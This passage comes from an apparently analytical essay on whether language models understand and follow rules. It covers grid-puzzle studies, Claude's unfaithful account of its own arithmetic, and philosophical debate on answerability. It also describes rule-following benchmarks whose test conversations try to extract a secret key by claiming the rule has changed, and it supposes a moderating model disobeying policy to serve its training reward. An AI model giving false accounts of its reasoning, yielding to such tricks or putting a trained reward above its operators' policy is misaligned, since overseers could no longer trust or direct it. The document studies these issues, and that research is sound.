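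The figures also show that a model can often answer correctly while stating an unintended rule. In the main experiment, o3 stated an unintended rule that fitted the examples for about 137 of the 480 puzzles, and about 76 of its answers to those puzzles were right. Checking the answers alone would therefore miss the unintended rule more than half the time. The other 61 or so answers make up about half of all o3's wrong answers. When o3 stated the intended rule, about 96% of its answers were correct.

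This changed when the researchers presented the same puzzles as pictures. o3 still stated the intended rule for 40% of them but solved only 29.2%. It solved about half of the puzzles for which it had stated the intended rule. The gap was wider for Gemini, which stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the puzzles and produced a correct grid for 5.8%. The researchers found that models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly in the wrong place. A low score on pictures therefore left out some puzzles for which the model had stated the intended rule, just as a high score on digits had included some for which it had stated an unintended one.

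With digits as input, Claude gave the intended rule in 29.6% of the cases where its grid was wrong, or about 64 puzzles. Some of these may have been trivial failures, because the researchers required the grid in a particular format. But accepting other formats would have raised Claude's score only from 55.0% to 59.2%, so formatting could explain at most about 20 of the 64.

We also don't know whether the rules that models stated produced their grids. Beger and colleagues judged that every model's grids, correct or not, agreed with its stated rules more than 90% of the time, far better than GPT-3's record. But the models were asked to write the rule before the grid, so they might have fitted the grid to the rule they had just written. Their rules for the same puzzle also weren't very stable. When the researchers ran a sample of puzzles three times, the class of the rule stayed the same in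 all three runs only about 55% of the time.

They also have some behavioural evidence that a later model, GPT-5.2, relied on the digits too. They replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", which should make no difference to anyone who is thinking about coloured objects. On the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a related and harder test, GPT-5.2 scored 77.2% and 80.8% in two runs with digits, but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. Symbols may be harder for a model to process, since it has seen far fewer grids written that way. In either case, the score with digits is a poor guide to how the model would do on the same puzzles in another form.

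### A correct method that the model did not use

With the grid puzzles, researchers could compare the model's rule only with its answer, whereas Anthropic's researchers could compare an explanation with what happened inside the network. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated that the sum was roughly 88 to 97. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and 95 is the only number in that range that does.

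When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and many texts describe it. The method is correct and gives 95, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it.

Unlike GPT-3, which sorted correctly but could not state a rule, Claude added correctly and stated a correct rule. Anyone who judged it only by its answers and explanations would have put it among the undisputed cases, in which a model uses a concept well and explains it well. Only the comparison with its internal activity showed that the explanation was not faithful.

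Claude's explanation still had some value, because in ordinary conversation "How did you get that?" is often a request to show that the answer is right, and carrying the 1 does show that. The reply is therefore some evidence that Claude understands why 36 + 59 is 95. But it is a misleading guide to which sums Claude will get wrong, because errors in a rough estimate would follow a different pattern from errors in carrying.

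A short exchange with one small model that answered at once is limited evidence about other models. A model that writes out its working before it answers may or may not use the steps it writes. Qwen3-32B evidently did not use them, since it recorded the wrong carries and still gave the right sums.

### Correct definitions and failed applications

The best-known evidence of the opposite mismatch comes from a study by Mancoridis and colleagues, in which seven models nearly always defined concepts correctly but often failed to apply them. The importance of this result depends partly on the tasks. When the researchers asked a model to produce an example of a concept, they set extra conditions. The model might have to write an analogy that involved friendship, used dialogue and contained the word "gravity", or construct a game in which both players had a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever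 the other player does). In the editing tasks, it might have to complete a haiku with missing words, or change a game so that it no longer illustrated a given concept.

The sorting tasks varied in difficulty. Doctoral students in economics wrote the examples for game theory. For psychological biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged each post. The model had to say, for instance, whether a poster showed the spotlight effect, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice us.

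Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to produce a suitable example of a concept it had defined 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven models that reasoned at length before answering, failed 39% of the time and did no better at editing than the worst of the others. A stricter test of understanding required a model to sort several examples correctly as well as define the concept. Models that passed it were only slightly more likely to answer ten further questions correctly.

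In another experiment, each model produced an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and then judged its own work in a separate conversation. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means agreement no better than guessing, the average score was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it disagreed with itself about a third of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition does not guarantee understanding in people either. It adds that the researchers never gave the same tasks to people. Both objections are fair. The researchers claim that no human would give the combination of answers they found, and the obvious way to check that is to test people. They acknowledge that a definition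 may not be enough for some concepts, and they give examples of errors they think people who understood the concept would not make. Even the post's writer doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

The post also accuses the researchers of inflating the failure rates by doubling them. According to the original table, they doubled only the rate for the sorting task, where a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. The post halves the rates for producing and editing examples too, and so reports them as 20% when they were 40%.

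A wrong answer can also have causes other than misunderstanding. A model may have the concept of an analogy and still leave out a required word, such as "gravity". It may correctly take a haiku to have lines of five, seven and five syllables and still miscount them, as people do when they are unsure how many syllables "fire" has. This problem affects the automatic procedure the researchers used to estimate how common misunderstandings are. They had a model write questions related to one it had answered correctly, answer them, and grade its own answers. They counted every disagreement between answer and grade as a misunderstanding, and concluded that the true rate of misunderstanding must be at least as high as the rate of disagreement. But an arithmetic slip in a question about compound interest is not a misunderstanding of interest, so the procedure does not give a reliable lower limit.

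### Tests of newer models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same approach to newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. This was not a repetition of the original study, because they used 400 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 instead of familiar concepts such as "haiku". Solving a puzzle in the usual way requires applying its rule to a new grid. The researchers added five other tasks for each puzzle:

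- write the rule as a computer program;
- say which of five pairs of grids follow it;
- produce a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to one that could have produced it.

GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude solved 84–89% of the puzzles on the usual test, but they passed all five of the other tasks on only about 38–58%. Two cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, passed all five on 39% and 21%. On 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen in training, none of the five models passed all the tasks on more than 8%. The extra tasks also changed the ranking, as Kimi had the lowest score on the usual test but did about as well as Claude on the five tasks together.

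Much of the drop is expected when a model must succeed five times instead of once. If a model passed each task 85% of the time and its failures were unrelated, it would pass all five only about 44% of the time. The researchers allow for this, and they tested whether varied tasks reveal anything that repeating a single task does not. They used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had previously passed every task. Giving it all five tasks once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and giving it a single task five times did so in 20.2%. Since repeating one task exposed failures about four-fifths as often, a large part of what looks like a gap between stating a rule and using it may be general inconsistency across all the tasks.

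The programs allow an exact comparison between a model's stated rule and its other answers. When a model had written a correct program and then answered another task wrongly, its program agreed with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time on the older puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a correct program will nearly always reject a wrong answer, so agreement would be low even for a careful person who made an occasional slip. It would be more informative to compare how often models fail the other tasks when they have written a correct program and when they have not.

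Each task also took place in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again from the examples and may have settled on a different one. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but on only 146 in both. Testing whether a model can apply the rule it has stated would require showing it its own program, or the same rule in words, and then asking it to judge a pair of grids. If most of the errors disappeared, they had come from failing to find the same rule again.

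In these results, the models seem better at using rules than at stating them, which does not fit the simple picture of a model that recites rules it cannot use. Writing the program was among the hardest tasks, and on the new puzzles it was the hardest for every model, with success rates of 6–25%. Working backwards from a finished grid was the easiest, at 29–71%. However, the program test was stricter, since the researchers checked a program against hundreds of grids and a backwards solution against only one. They also ran the models at low reasoning settings to save money, so higher settings might have raised scores on all the tasks.

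Some of the sorting errors also need cautious treatment. Models were worst at rejecting wrong answers that people had given, and even GPT-5.4 accepted 47% of these on the new puzzles. Many of these answers come from a sensible but unintended reading of the examples, and any small set of examples fits more than one rule. A model that accepts such an answer may have read the puzzle the same way the person did.

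### Misunderstanding, failed execution and disobedience

Suppose the moderating model correctly states that its policy is to remove any post that conveys an intention to harm someone, but then leaves up "Lovely children. It would be a shame if they had an accident." At least three reasons could explain why it breaks a rule it can state.

The model may have misunderstood the rule, perhaps by counting an intention as conveyed only if the writer states it outright. Its statement would use the company's words, but the rule it applies would be narrower. We would then expect it to make the same mistake with other veiled threats, however short and simple the posts, and to answer no when asked directly whether the writer conveys an intention to harm.

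The model may instead have understood the rule but failed to carry it out. In a long thread, it may lose track of who is speaking to whom, and so miss that the remark comes from a man with a grudge. Such failures usually vary from one attempt to the next, become more common as cases get longer or harder, and become rarer when the model has more time or better tools. The grids o3 produced from pictures fit this description, since o3 often stated the intended rule and then misread or misplaced something. Being able to run programs raised its score on pictures from 5.6% to 29.2%.

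The third possibility is disobedience. The model may recognise that the policy requires it to remove the post, be able to remove it, and still leave it up because something else influences its behaviour more. For example, its training may have rewarded it for keeping people on the site. This need not involve resentment or a plan. We would expect the errors to depend on how removing the post would affect whatever the training rewarded, not on how hard the post is to understand. If we asked about the post in a separate conversation, where nothing else was at stake, the model might well classify it as a violation.

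The same wrong answer can fit all three descriptions, so choosing between them takes further tests. For example, GPT-4o failed to write an ABAB poem but recognised afterwards that its lines did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues treat such conflicts as signs of an incoherent concept, but failed execution seems the likelier explanation here. Someone who can see that a poem fails to rhyme has grasped at least part of what rhyming requires, and many people can recognise a limerick but not write one. The case for a misunderstanding would have been stronger if GPT-4o had insisted that the words rhymed.

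In other cases the model breaks no rule that it has stated. When Gemini ranked objects by the digits for their colours, it applied the rule it gave, though the puzzle's designers had intended a different one. Claude described its method falsely when it said it carried the 1, but its sum was correct by the rules of addition. Neither case fits any of the three descriptions, and an evaluator would be wrong to count either as a failure to follow a stated rule.

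None of these experiments was designed to detect disobedience, and it would be an odd explanation for most of the results. For example, a model had no evident reason to write a bad haiku on purpose. Disobedience matters more as a possible explanation when a model acts on someone's behalf and breaking a rule would help it finish the job. A model that goes beyond what it was authorised to do may be disobeying, but it may also have misunderstood the limits or lost track of them.

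What a company should do next depends on the cause. If the model misunderstands the policy, a clearer version with examples of veiled threats may help. If it loses its place in long threads, a clearer policy will do little, and the model needs shorter inputs or more room to work. If it disobeys the policy, asking it to recite the policy more accurately won't help, because it could already recite it.

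## Whether a language model can be answerable to a rule

Suppose Priya leaves up a post that the policy plainly required her to remove. Her manager can ask her why, and she may point out something he missed or admit the mistake and take the post down. If she does neither, he can reprimand her. Priya is *answerable* to the policy, meaning that other people can fairly ask her to justify what she did, and she must then justify it or take it back. If the moderating model leaves up the same post, its developers can find out what went wrong and retrain it, but it is less clear that the model owed anyone a justification.

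Philosophers who follow Brandom hold that using a concept involves taking on commitments, so a system that can never be answerable for anything can't have concepts at all. They disagree about whether a language model could be answerable.

### Conceptual understanding without awareness

Brandom calls conceptual understanding *sapience*. He contrasts it with *sentience*, the awareness that animals have as they find their way around and pursue what they need. Many philosophers think sapience requires sentience. In *Sapience without sentience* (2026), Simonelli takes an inferentialist approach to language models and suggests that a system could be sapient without being sentient.

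Brandom's theory is compatible with this view, because he defines commitment, entitlement and incompatibility without mentioning experience. When Priya says that Dan's post was a threat, she is committed to consequences she has never thought of, so the commitment can't consist in anything she feels.

The opposing tradition treats consciousness as part of understanding. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) traces this tradition to John Searle's story of a man who knows no Chinese but produces sensible Chinese replies by following a rulebook. Under the paper's definition, a system without immediate subjective experience doesn't consciously understand a task, even if it performs the task accurately. But the man in Searle's story and Brandom's parrot are both conscious, so whatever they lack isn't awareness in general. Consciousness might still be necessary for understanding, but an inferentialist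 would want an argument for that, and Searle's story doesn't provide one.

### Matching the norms and taking part in them

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* starts from the same theory as Simonelli but reaches the opposite conclusion about current models. Sambrotta (2026) sets out and defends its argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. On this account, a claim gets its meaning from its inferential connections, which exist because people hold one another to what they say. Understanding a claim therefore requires taking part in this practice. A model's outputs often fit the right inferential patterns, but this is only conformity, and treating conformity as enough means accepting regularism. A model could therefore write exactly what a competent speaker would write without understanding any of it.

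Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, had illustrated a similar distinction between conforming to a norm and participating in it. A program that captions photographs may reliably produce "there is a tiger" for pictures of tigers, but a person who says the same thing can treat the norm as a reason and argue about it. If a friend thinks the animal is a leopard, they can discuss stripes and spots. The friend can also question the norm itself, as happened in 1893, when the US Supreme Court had to decide whether tomatoes were fruit or vegetables for tax purposes. It chose vegetables, although biologists would call them fruit.

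Such corrections are common. Schlangen cites one study in which about half of very young children's attempts to say something led to some kind of repair, and another that found an attempt at repair every 1.4 minutes in adult conversation. He concluded that the language systems of 2022 could only conform, because their developers optimised them for accuracy and not for this sort of exchange.

That was a reasonable way to tell the two apart in 2022, but it works less well now. Sambrotta accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but calls all of this a simulation of assertion. The argument therefore can't rest on anything the chatbots visibly fail to do in these exchanges, and Sambrotta bases it instead on how developers train them.

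### Does the training settle what a model has learned?

According to the argument from training, developers adjust a language model to make likely sequences of words more probable. The model therefore learns only which words tend to follow which others. Facts about which words follow others aren't facts about which inferences are correct, so the model isn't sensitive to inferential norms.

The second step doesn't follow from the first, and Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy. The network that added numbers modulo 113 went from memorised sums to a general method while its training objective stayed the same, so nobody could have told from the objective which method it was using. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that if a concept's meaning depends on its relations to other concepts, we can't determine it from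 a model's architecture, data or objective, and have to examine how the model's internal states relate to one another. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, likewise deny that the slogan "LLMs can only predict next-tokens" implies any fundamental limit on cognition.

The third step is correct that a list of regularities doesn't specify which of them are correct, as the objection to regularism showed, but this doesn't help the argument. A complete description of Priya's neurons would also list only causes and regularities, and nobody concludes from this that she is insensitive to reasons. If describing a model in terms of probabilities rules out norms, describing Priya in terms of neurons should rule them out too.

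*Limits for learning with Language Models* (2023) offers a mathematical proof that language models can't learn entailment and consistency as formal semantics defines them, which would be a much stronger version of the argument. It concentrates on words such as "every". According to the paper, models can't learn concepts beyond the first level of the Borel hierarchy, a classification of sets by how complicated a construction they need. Even if the proof is sound, formal semantics defines entailment over infinitely many possible circumstances, whereas most of the inferences that matter for "threat" are material ones, which new facts can overturn. People also learn "every" from finitely many sentences, so a defender of the argument would have to explain why no similar proof applies to people.

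The training also involves more than word sequences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common part of post-training, a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. As Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, explain, developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. They adjust it to make the following quantity small, on average:

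−ln σ(*r*(preferred reply) − *r*(rejected reply)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The quantity is about 0.13 if the preferred reply scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, so the adjustments push the reward model towards scoring replies as people would. The developers then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Someone who rejects a reply because it calls a doctor's letter a threat has judged an inference to be bad, and that judgement affects what the language model learns.

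Sambrotta thinks this kind of training falls short. Adults who correct a child classify what she said as wrong, but they also treat her as having committed herself to something and as having to put it right. A person who ranks two anonymous replies doesn't treat the model that way. This is a real difference between a child's upbringing and a model's, but it concerns how people treat the learner and doesn't settle what the learner ends up able to do. Sellars thought that parents have to shape a child's speech before she can grasp any rule, so for a while they correct someone who can't yet answer for what she says.

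### Inferentialism as a description of models

Arai and Tsugawa think that inferentialism suits language models better than rival theories of meaning do. The usual theory is distributional semantics, which holds that a word's meaning depends on the contexts it occurs in. Early systems gave each word a fixed list of numbers based on its contexts, and adding the lists for "king" and "woman" gave roughly the same result as adding those for "queen" and "man". Models that adjust each list to the surrounding sentence do less well at this arithmetic, and Arai and Tsugawa think distributional semantics isn't enough to explain them. They also reject truth-conditional semantics, which explains a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it is true, because they think that what counts as true for a model depends on its training data. They also favor inferentialism because it doesn't start from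 what speakers intend or experience, so they can apply it without deciding whether models have minds.

The case against truth conditions is the weakest part of this argument. The objection is that the theory would make a model's outputs meaningless, which is counterintuitive. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless*, accept that conclusion because they think literal meaning depends on intentions of a kind that models can't plausibly have. They also argue that conceptual roles can't replace those intentions. They may be wrong, but an appeal to intuition won't show it. It's also not obvious that models manage without representing anything beyond words, since a network trained only on lists of Othello moves turned out to represent the board.

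Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge considerable tension between Brandom's commitments and the way a network processes language. Their proposal also concerns a different question from Sambrotta's. A theory of inferential roles may describe very well how a model goes from one sentence to another even if the model is not committed to any of them.

Theories about reference don't show that a model is answerable to a rule either. The words on a parking sign refer to cars, but the sign isn't answerable for anything. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words may inherit their reference from the community whose texts it learned from, much as people can refer to a distant galaxy they have never seen. If they are right, "threat" in the model's verdict refers to threats, but the model may still not be answerable to the rule.

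### Attributed commitments and real ones

Brandom holds that commitments exist only because people attribute them to one another and keep track of them. If so, it seems people could also attribute them to a model. Suppose the moderating model says on Monday that Dan's post was a threat and on Tuesday that Dan conveyed no intention to harm anyone. Priya tells the model that it can't hold both claims, and she refuses to rely on either until it gives one up, as she would with a colleague.

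The dispute is over whether people can make a model committed to a rule by treating it as committed. If a bishop goes missing from a chess set, two players can agree to use a bottle cap, and the cap is then a bishop because they treat it as one. But they can't make the cap a third player this way, since a player has to make moves. If being committed is like being a bishop, people can decide that models are committed, but if it is like being a player, they can decide this only if the model can already do certain things.

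*Asymmetric Communication* is closer to the first answer than its conclusion suggests. It says that undertaking a commitment depends on the speaker's position in a practice. Others must be able to challenge and sanction her, and she must bear the consequences if she loses her entitlement. It argues that people currently do all the assessing and bear all the accountability in exchanges with models, and that making models more capable won't change this. It accepts that models can sometimes predict or describe their own behaviour, but doesn't count such reports as commitments, because a model can produce them reliably without anyone holding it to them.

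If people confer the standing, they might one day confer it on a machine, and the paper leaves open whether future institutions could do so. This creates a tension in the position, because the present asymmetry between people and machines then seems to reflect only how people have arranged things so far.

The second answer is more plausible, because people can attribute commitments to anything. Someone could criticize a thermostat for contradicting itself, but that would not make it answerable to a rule. The participants in Brandom's account also keep track of each other's commitments, which a thermostat can't do. So attributing commitments to something shows that it is answerable only if the attribution is appropriate, and the dispute is about what would make it appropriate.

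### What a model would need

Being answerable to a rule doesn't require *lasting memory*, because forgetting a promise doesn't cancel it. If Priya signed an undertaking and then lost her memory, she would still be bound by it, but her colleagues could hardly hold her to it unless someone showed her the document. A model has the text of the current conversation, and software can supply a log of earlier ones. The log must also make the right difference to what the model does next. If a model reads its own verdict from Monday and carries on as if somebody else had written it, it has a record but doesn't treat the record as binding.

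Self-correction bears more directly on whether a model can be answerable to a rule. Mohiz Muhammad pressed a language model in ways suggested by Brandom's theory, first by moving the discussion to morally loaded vocabulary and then by stipulating a finding that clashed with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". One such exchange is weak evidence about models in general, but it illustrates a useful distinction between announcing a withdrawal and making one. For example, a moderator might say "you're right, I withdraw that" but leave the warning on Dan's account.

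A model that gives up a verdict whenever somebody objects may not be sensitive to whether the objection is any good. To be answerable to the policy, it would have to give way to good objections and resist bad ones.

A *stake in the outcome* seems less important. Schlangen says that a system can't make commitments because it can't "suffer the consequences", so the organisation that deploys it must take responsibility for them. He is surely right about who should take responsibility now. But a retired judge who gives an opinion on someone else's case commits herself to it, even if she has nothing to lose by being wrong. A stake gives people a motive to be careful and gives others a reason to trust them, but it doesn't seem to be what commits them to a claim.

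*Liability to sanction* is harder to assess, because people sanction one another in different ways. The mildest sanction is to stop taking someone's word, and a company can do that to a model by having Priya check its verdicts. The company can also retrain the model, which changes its future behaviour as a reprimand might change Priya's. But recalibrating a photocell changes its behaviour too, and nobody would call that a sanction. One difference is that Priya can see a reprimand as a response to what she did, and can dispute it if it is unfair. A model might be able to do something similar in a conversation.

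If a sanction also has to hurt, only a creature with feelings or interests can be answerable, and Simonelli's separation of sapience from sentience is hard to maintain. An inferentialist who wants to keep the separation should therefore say that losing credibility is a sufficient sanction. This fits Brandom's account, because we hold Priya to her claims to settle which of them others may rely on, and making her suffer doesn't help. It also makes answerability easier to attain than Sambrotta supposes.

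### Is the verdict an assertion?

Sanctions come up again when we ask whether a model asserts anything by outputting "this post is a threat". Butlin and Viebahn, in *AI Assertion* (2023), are among those who think that an output's form doesn't determine whether it is an assertion. As Sambrotta reports, they emphasise two further conditions, *descriptive function* and *sanctionability*. Roughly, the output's function must be to describe how things are, and its producer must be open to sanction for getting it wrong. The moderating model's verdict plausibly meets the first condition because the company uses it to find out which posts are threats, whereas the same words in a story written for a user would not. Whether the verdict meets the second condition depends on what counts as a sanction. Sambrotta accepts both conditions but thinks that a speaker must also respond to inferential norms.

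Sambrotta considers three other accounts of what a model is doing:

- In *proxy assertion*, the model speaks on behalf of some person or organisation. Sambrotta objects that in ordinary chatbot use nobody clearly stands behind the content.
- In *proto-assertion*, the model is partway to asserting, like a child who is learning to talk. Sambrotta objects that models aren't partly sensitive to inferential norms, because they respond to statistical norms instead.
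- In *make-believe*, users treat the output as if somebody had asserted it. Sambrotta finds this helpful, since it explains why the outputs seem so much like assertions.

Sambrotta adds his own proposal, that the outputs are *degenerate speech acts*. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some acts fail when the conditions for them don't hold, as when somebody with no authority pronounces a couple married. On Sambrotta's view, a model's output has the form of an assertion, but there is no speaker who could take on the commitment.

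The objection to proto-assertion relies on the argument from training, so proto-assertion is still available if that argument fails. The objection to proxy assertion doesn't apply to the moderating model, because the model clearly acts on behalf of the company, which set it up, wrote the policy and enforces the verdicts. Make-believe is a poor description of what happens when Dan loses his account and appeals, because the company really has accused him of making threats, by means of the model. He is entitled to an answer from the company whatever we decide about the model.

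### What tests could show and what they could not

Some of the disagreement is about what models can do, which an evaluator could test. Suppose the moderating model has classified 100 posts as threats, all correctly given the information it had. For 50 of them, the evaluator supplies a fact that undermines the verdict, for example that the author was quoting a film. For the other 50, she makes an irrelevant objection, such as that the post contains no swear words. If the model withdraws 45 verdicts in the first group and 4 in the second, it is distinguishing good objections from bad ones. If it withdraws 45 and 42, it mostly gives in when somebody disagrees.

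She should then check what else changes. After withdrawing a verdict, the model should drop the advice it based on that verdict and keep the advice that had other grounds. She can give it a log of its decisions in a new conversation and see whether it points out that two of them conflict. She can also contradict herself and see whether it objects, since a participant assesses others as well as being assessed. These results would bear on Sambrotta's claim that current models lack even partial sensitivity to inferential norms. A supporter of the claim might dismiss any success as a better simulation, but if no result could count against the claim, it isn't about what models can do, and facts about their training can't support it either.

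Looking inside the model would help to answer that reply. If the same internal state contributes to the verdict, the advice and the withdrawal of both, the model is less likely to have learned separately how people write when they back down. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports a similar view from the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who thinks we should settle whether models' words have meaning by studying their representations.

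No test of this kind could show that a model has the standing of someone who is answerable. A candidate for the bench may know the law better than any judge, but she isn't a judge until somebody appoints her, and watching her reason won't show whether anyone has. *Asymmetric Communication* is right about that much. Her performance is still relevant because it is the reason to appoint her or to refuse. Similarly, the evaluator's tests could give people a reason to treat a model as answerable for some of its claims, or not to. People would still have to decide who may challenge the model and what happens when it is wrong. If answerability requires consciousness, behaviour alone wouldn't establish whether the model is conscious either.

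The model's lack of standing counts more or less against its having concepts depending on which part of Brandom's theory one accepts. Griffin's dog can't be answerable for a claim about rabbits, but Griffin still thinks it has beliefs about them. Someone who agrees with him will ask only whether the model draws and judges the right inferences about threats. Anyone who accepts the whole theory has to accept that two systems could be alike in everything they do and everything that happens inside them, yet only one would have the concept of a threat, because people hold only that one answerable for what it says.

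## What an evaluator may claim from a model's behaviour

An evaluator can report a good deal about a model without deciding whether it is answerable to anyone. Suppose she has tested the moderating model and is reporting to the company. She could write that the model conformed to the policy on the posts she tested, that it follows the policy, or that it understands the policy. Each claim is stronger than the one before, so evidence sufficient for one may not be sufficient for the next.

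### Conforming, following and understanding

An evaluator needs only the posts and the verdicts to show that the model conformed. This claim means the same under every standard, because it doesn't concern what produced the verdicts. If she drew the posts at random, she can also put an upper bound on how often the model errs on similar posts, but that is still a claim about conformity.

To claim that the model follows the policy, the evaluator needs evidence that the policy guides the model's verdicts. Someone with a low standard will accept the claim if the model stays correct where rival rules would give different answers, and changes its verdicts when the company changes the policy. On the intermediate standards, this behaviour is only indirect evidence. The evaluator would also want to find the internal state that encodes the policy and show that altering it changes the verdicts. On the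 high standard, the model must be able to use the policy as a reason, for example by withdrawing a verdict when it learns that the post falls under an exemption for quotations.

A person can follow a rule that she hardly understands. If Priya's manager tells her to forward any post about estoppel to the lawyers, she can forward every post containing the word without knowing what estoppel is. So an evaluator who claims that a model understands a rule needs evidence that the model has the concepts in the rule. For the concept "threat", correctly sorting a wide range of cases may be enough on the low standard. The intermediate standards also require evidence about the mechanism, and the high standard also requires answers to questions about what follows from a threat.

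### What compliance scores measure

Benchmarks for rule-following mostly measure conformity. *Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early one, RULES, which has 14 short scenarios with a total of 19 rules. In one scenario, the model must never repeat a secret key. Some of the test conversations are harmless chat, some ask the model outright to break the rule, and others use tricks, such as telling the model that the rule has changed. A short program checks each reply for particular words. GPT-4 scored nearly perfectly, while most other models broke the rules in many cases.

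The program detects only the violations it was written to check for. If the password is "Open Sesame" and the model writes "open sesame", the model passes even though it has given the password away. The program's results also don't show why a model kept a secret. One version of the test includes a reply in the model's name, "I understand and will comply with the rules," but the researchers wrote it, so it isn't evidence that the model understands anything.

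Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, moved the same rules into the system prompt, where a developer gives a model its standing instructions. OpenAI's o3-mini passed 93.5% of these simple cases, GPT-4o 91.7% and DeepSeek R1 56.6%. On handwritten cases that used instructions from real applications, the same models passed 83.3%, 65.3% and 46.9%. GPT-4o's score on the simple cases was therefore a poor guide to its score on realistic ones. In a separate test, the pass rates of all the models fell towards zero as the number of rules in the prompt rose to 20.

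Their detailed results also show why a test needs rules that require an action as well as rules that forbid one. A model that never did anything would obey every prohibition, including a rule to keep a secret. One version of the small model Qwen 2.5 7B obeyed prohibitions in 96% of cases where the user asked it to break them, but it obeyed rules that required an action in only 2.4% of cases where the user asked it not to act.

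*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, tests for a rival rule of this kind. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to handle conflicts between developers' and users' instructions, and its pass rate on the handwritten cases rose from 82% to 89%. But a model could pass many such tests by learning the rule "if you see a password, refuse", so the researchers also changed some instructions to allow what they had forbidden. GPT-5-Mini's score on these cases rose from 79% to 100%. However, it had been trained on very similar cases, and its score on permitted requests from another source hardly changed (91% before and 90% after). The result is good evidence against that shortcut, but weaker evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar rules.

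### Changing the rule to see whether it matters

If a rule guides a model's verdicts, removing or changing the rule should sometimes change them. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave models a description of a case and a rule, for example from data protection law, and asked whether the case complied. They then kept the case the same and deleted the rule, replaced it with a rule from another field, or turned "must" into "must not". Four general-purpose models were 90–92% accurate with the original rules, but changing the rule changed only 7–9% of their verdicts. Deleting the rule changed their accuracy by at most four percentage points.

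The text of the rule evidently made little difference to most of the correct verdicts. But Priya, too, could remove most threats correctly before anybody showed her the policy, because she already knows what a threat is. The models may have learned the relevant law in training, or the descriptions may have given the answers away. The prompt also cut off each rule after 300 characters, so the part that mattered may have been missing. We can conclude that the models usually weren't relying on the supplied rule, but they may still have understood what it required.

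The researchers also looked at cases in which a model was right with the rule and wrong without it. Each of the four models had between 94 and 187 of these, out of nearly 4,000. When an unrelated rule replaced the right one, at least 73% of these verdicts changed. The choice of cases partly explains this, since a verdict that changes when the rule is removed will probably also change when an irrelevant rule replaces it. Still, the models seem to have used the rule in some cases and not in others, and their accuracy alone would not have shown which.

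This method detects whether a verdict changes, but not whether the new verdict is right under the new rule. To check this, an evaluator can give a familiar word an unfamiliar definition and score the answers by that definition. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) did this with programming languages, supplying complete rules that gave standard operators new meanings, as if "+" now meant "subtract". Eleven leading models of the time did well with the usual meanings but generally much worse with the new ones, which only a few handled well. *Absurd World* (2026) found similar failures in small tasks whose stated rules contradict what models have learned to expect.

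### Six scores for the moderating model

The evaluator can combine these ideas in a test of the moderating model. She begins with 300 ordinary posts, half of them threats. She adds 200 disguised or unusual threats, such as the remark about lovely children, and 200 harmless posts with violent words, such as recipes and film quotations. A model that removed everything would catch all the disguised threats but wrongly remove all the harmless posts.

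She then asks 200 yes-or-no questions about what follows from a threat, for instance whether Dan's post is still a threat after Maria has paid. For the next test, she tells the model to count a post as a threat if and only if it announces something the writer will do to the reader on a named day, pleasant or not. By this definition, "I'm bringing you a cake on Friday" is a threat and "I'll break your arm" is not. She uses 100 posts on which the new definition and the ordinary one disagree, so a model that kept using the ordinary definition would score zero.

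Finally, she asks the model to state the rule it uses. Two people who haven't seen its verdicts apply that rule to 200 difficult posts, and she records how often their verdicts match the model's. She gives 40 experienced moderators the same tests. The results in the table are invented.

| Test (all figures invented) | Cases | Model | Moderators' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar posts | 300 | 99% | 97% |
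| Disguised and unusual threats | 200 | 88% | 85% |
| Harmless posts with violent words | 200 | 95% | 94% |
| Inferences about what follows from a threat | 200 | 74% | 93% |
| Altered definition of "threat" | 100 | 61% | 90% |
| Agreement between stated rule and decisions | 200 | 71% | 76% |

On the narrow version of the low standard, the model has the concept of a threat if the moderators do, because it sorts all three groups of posts slightly better than they do.

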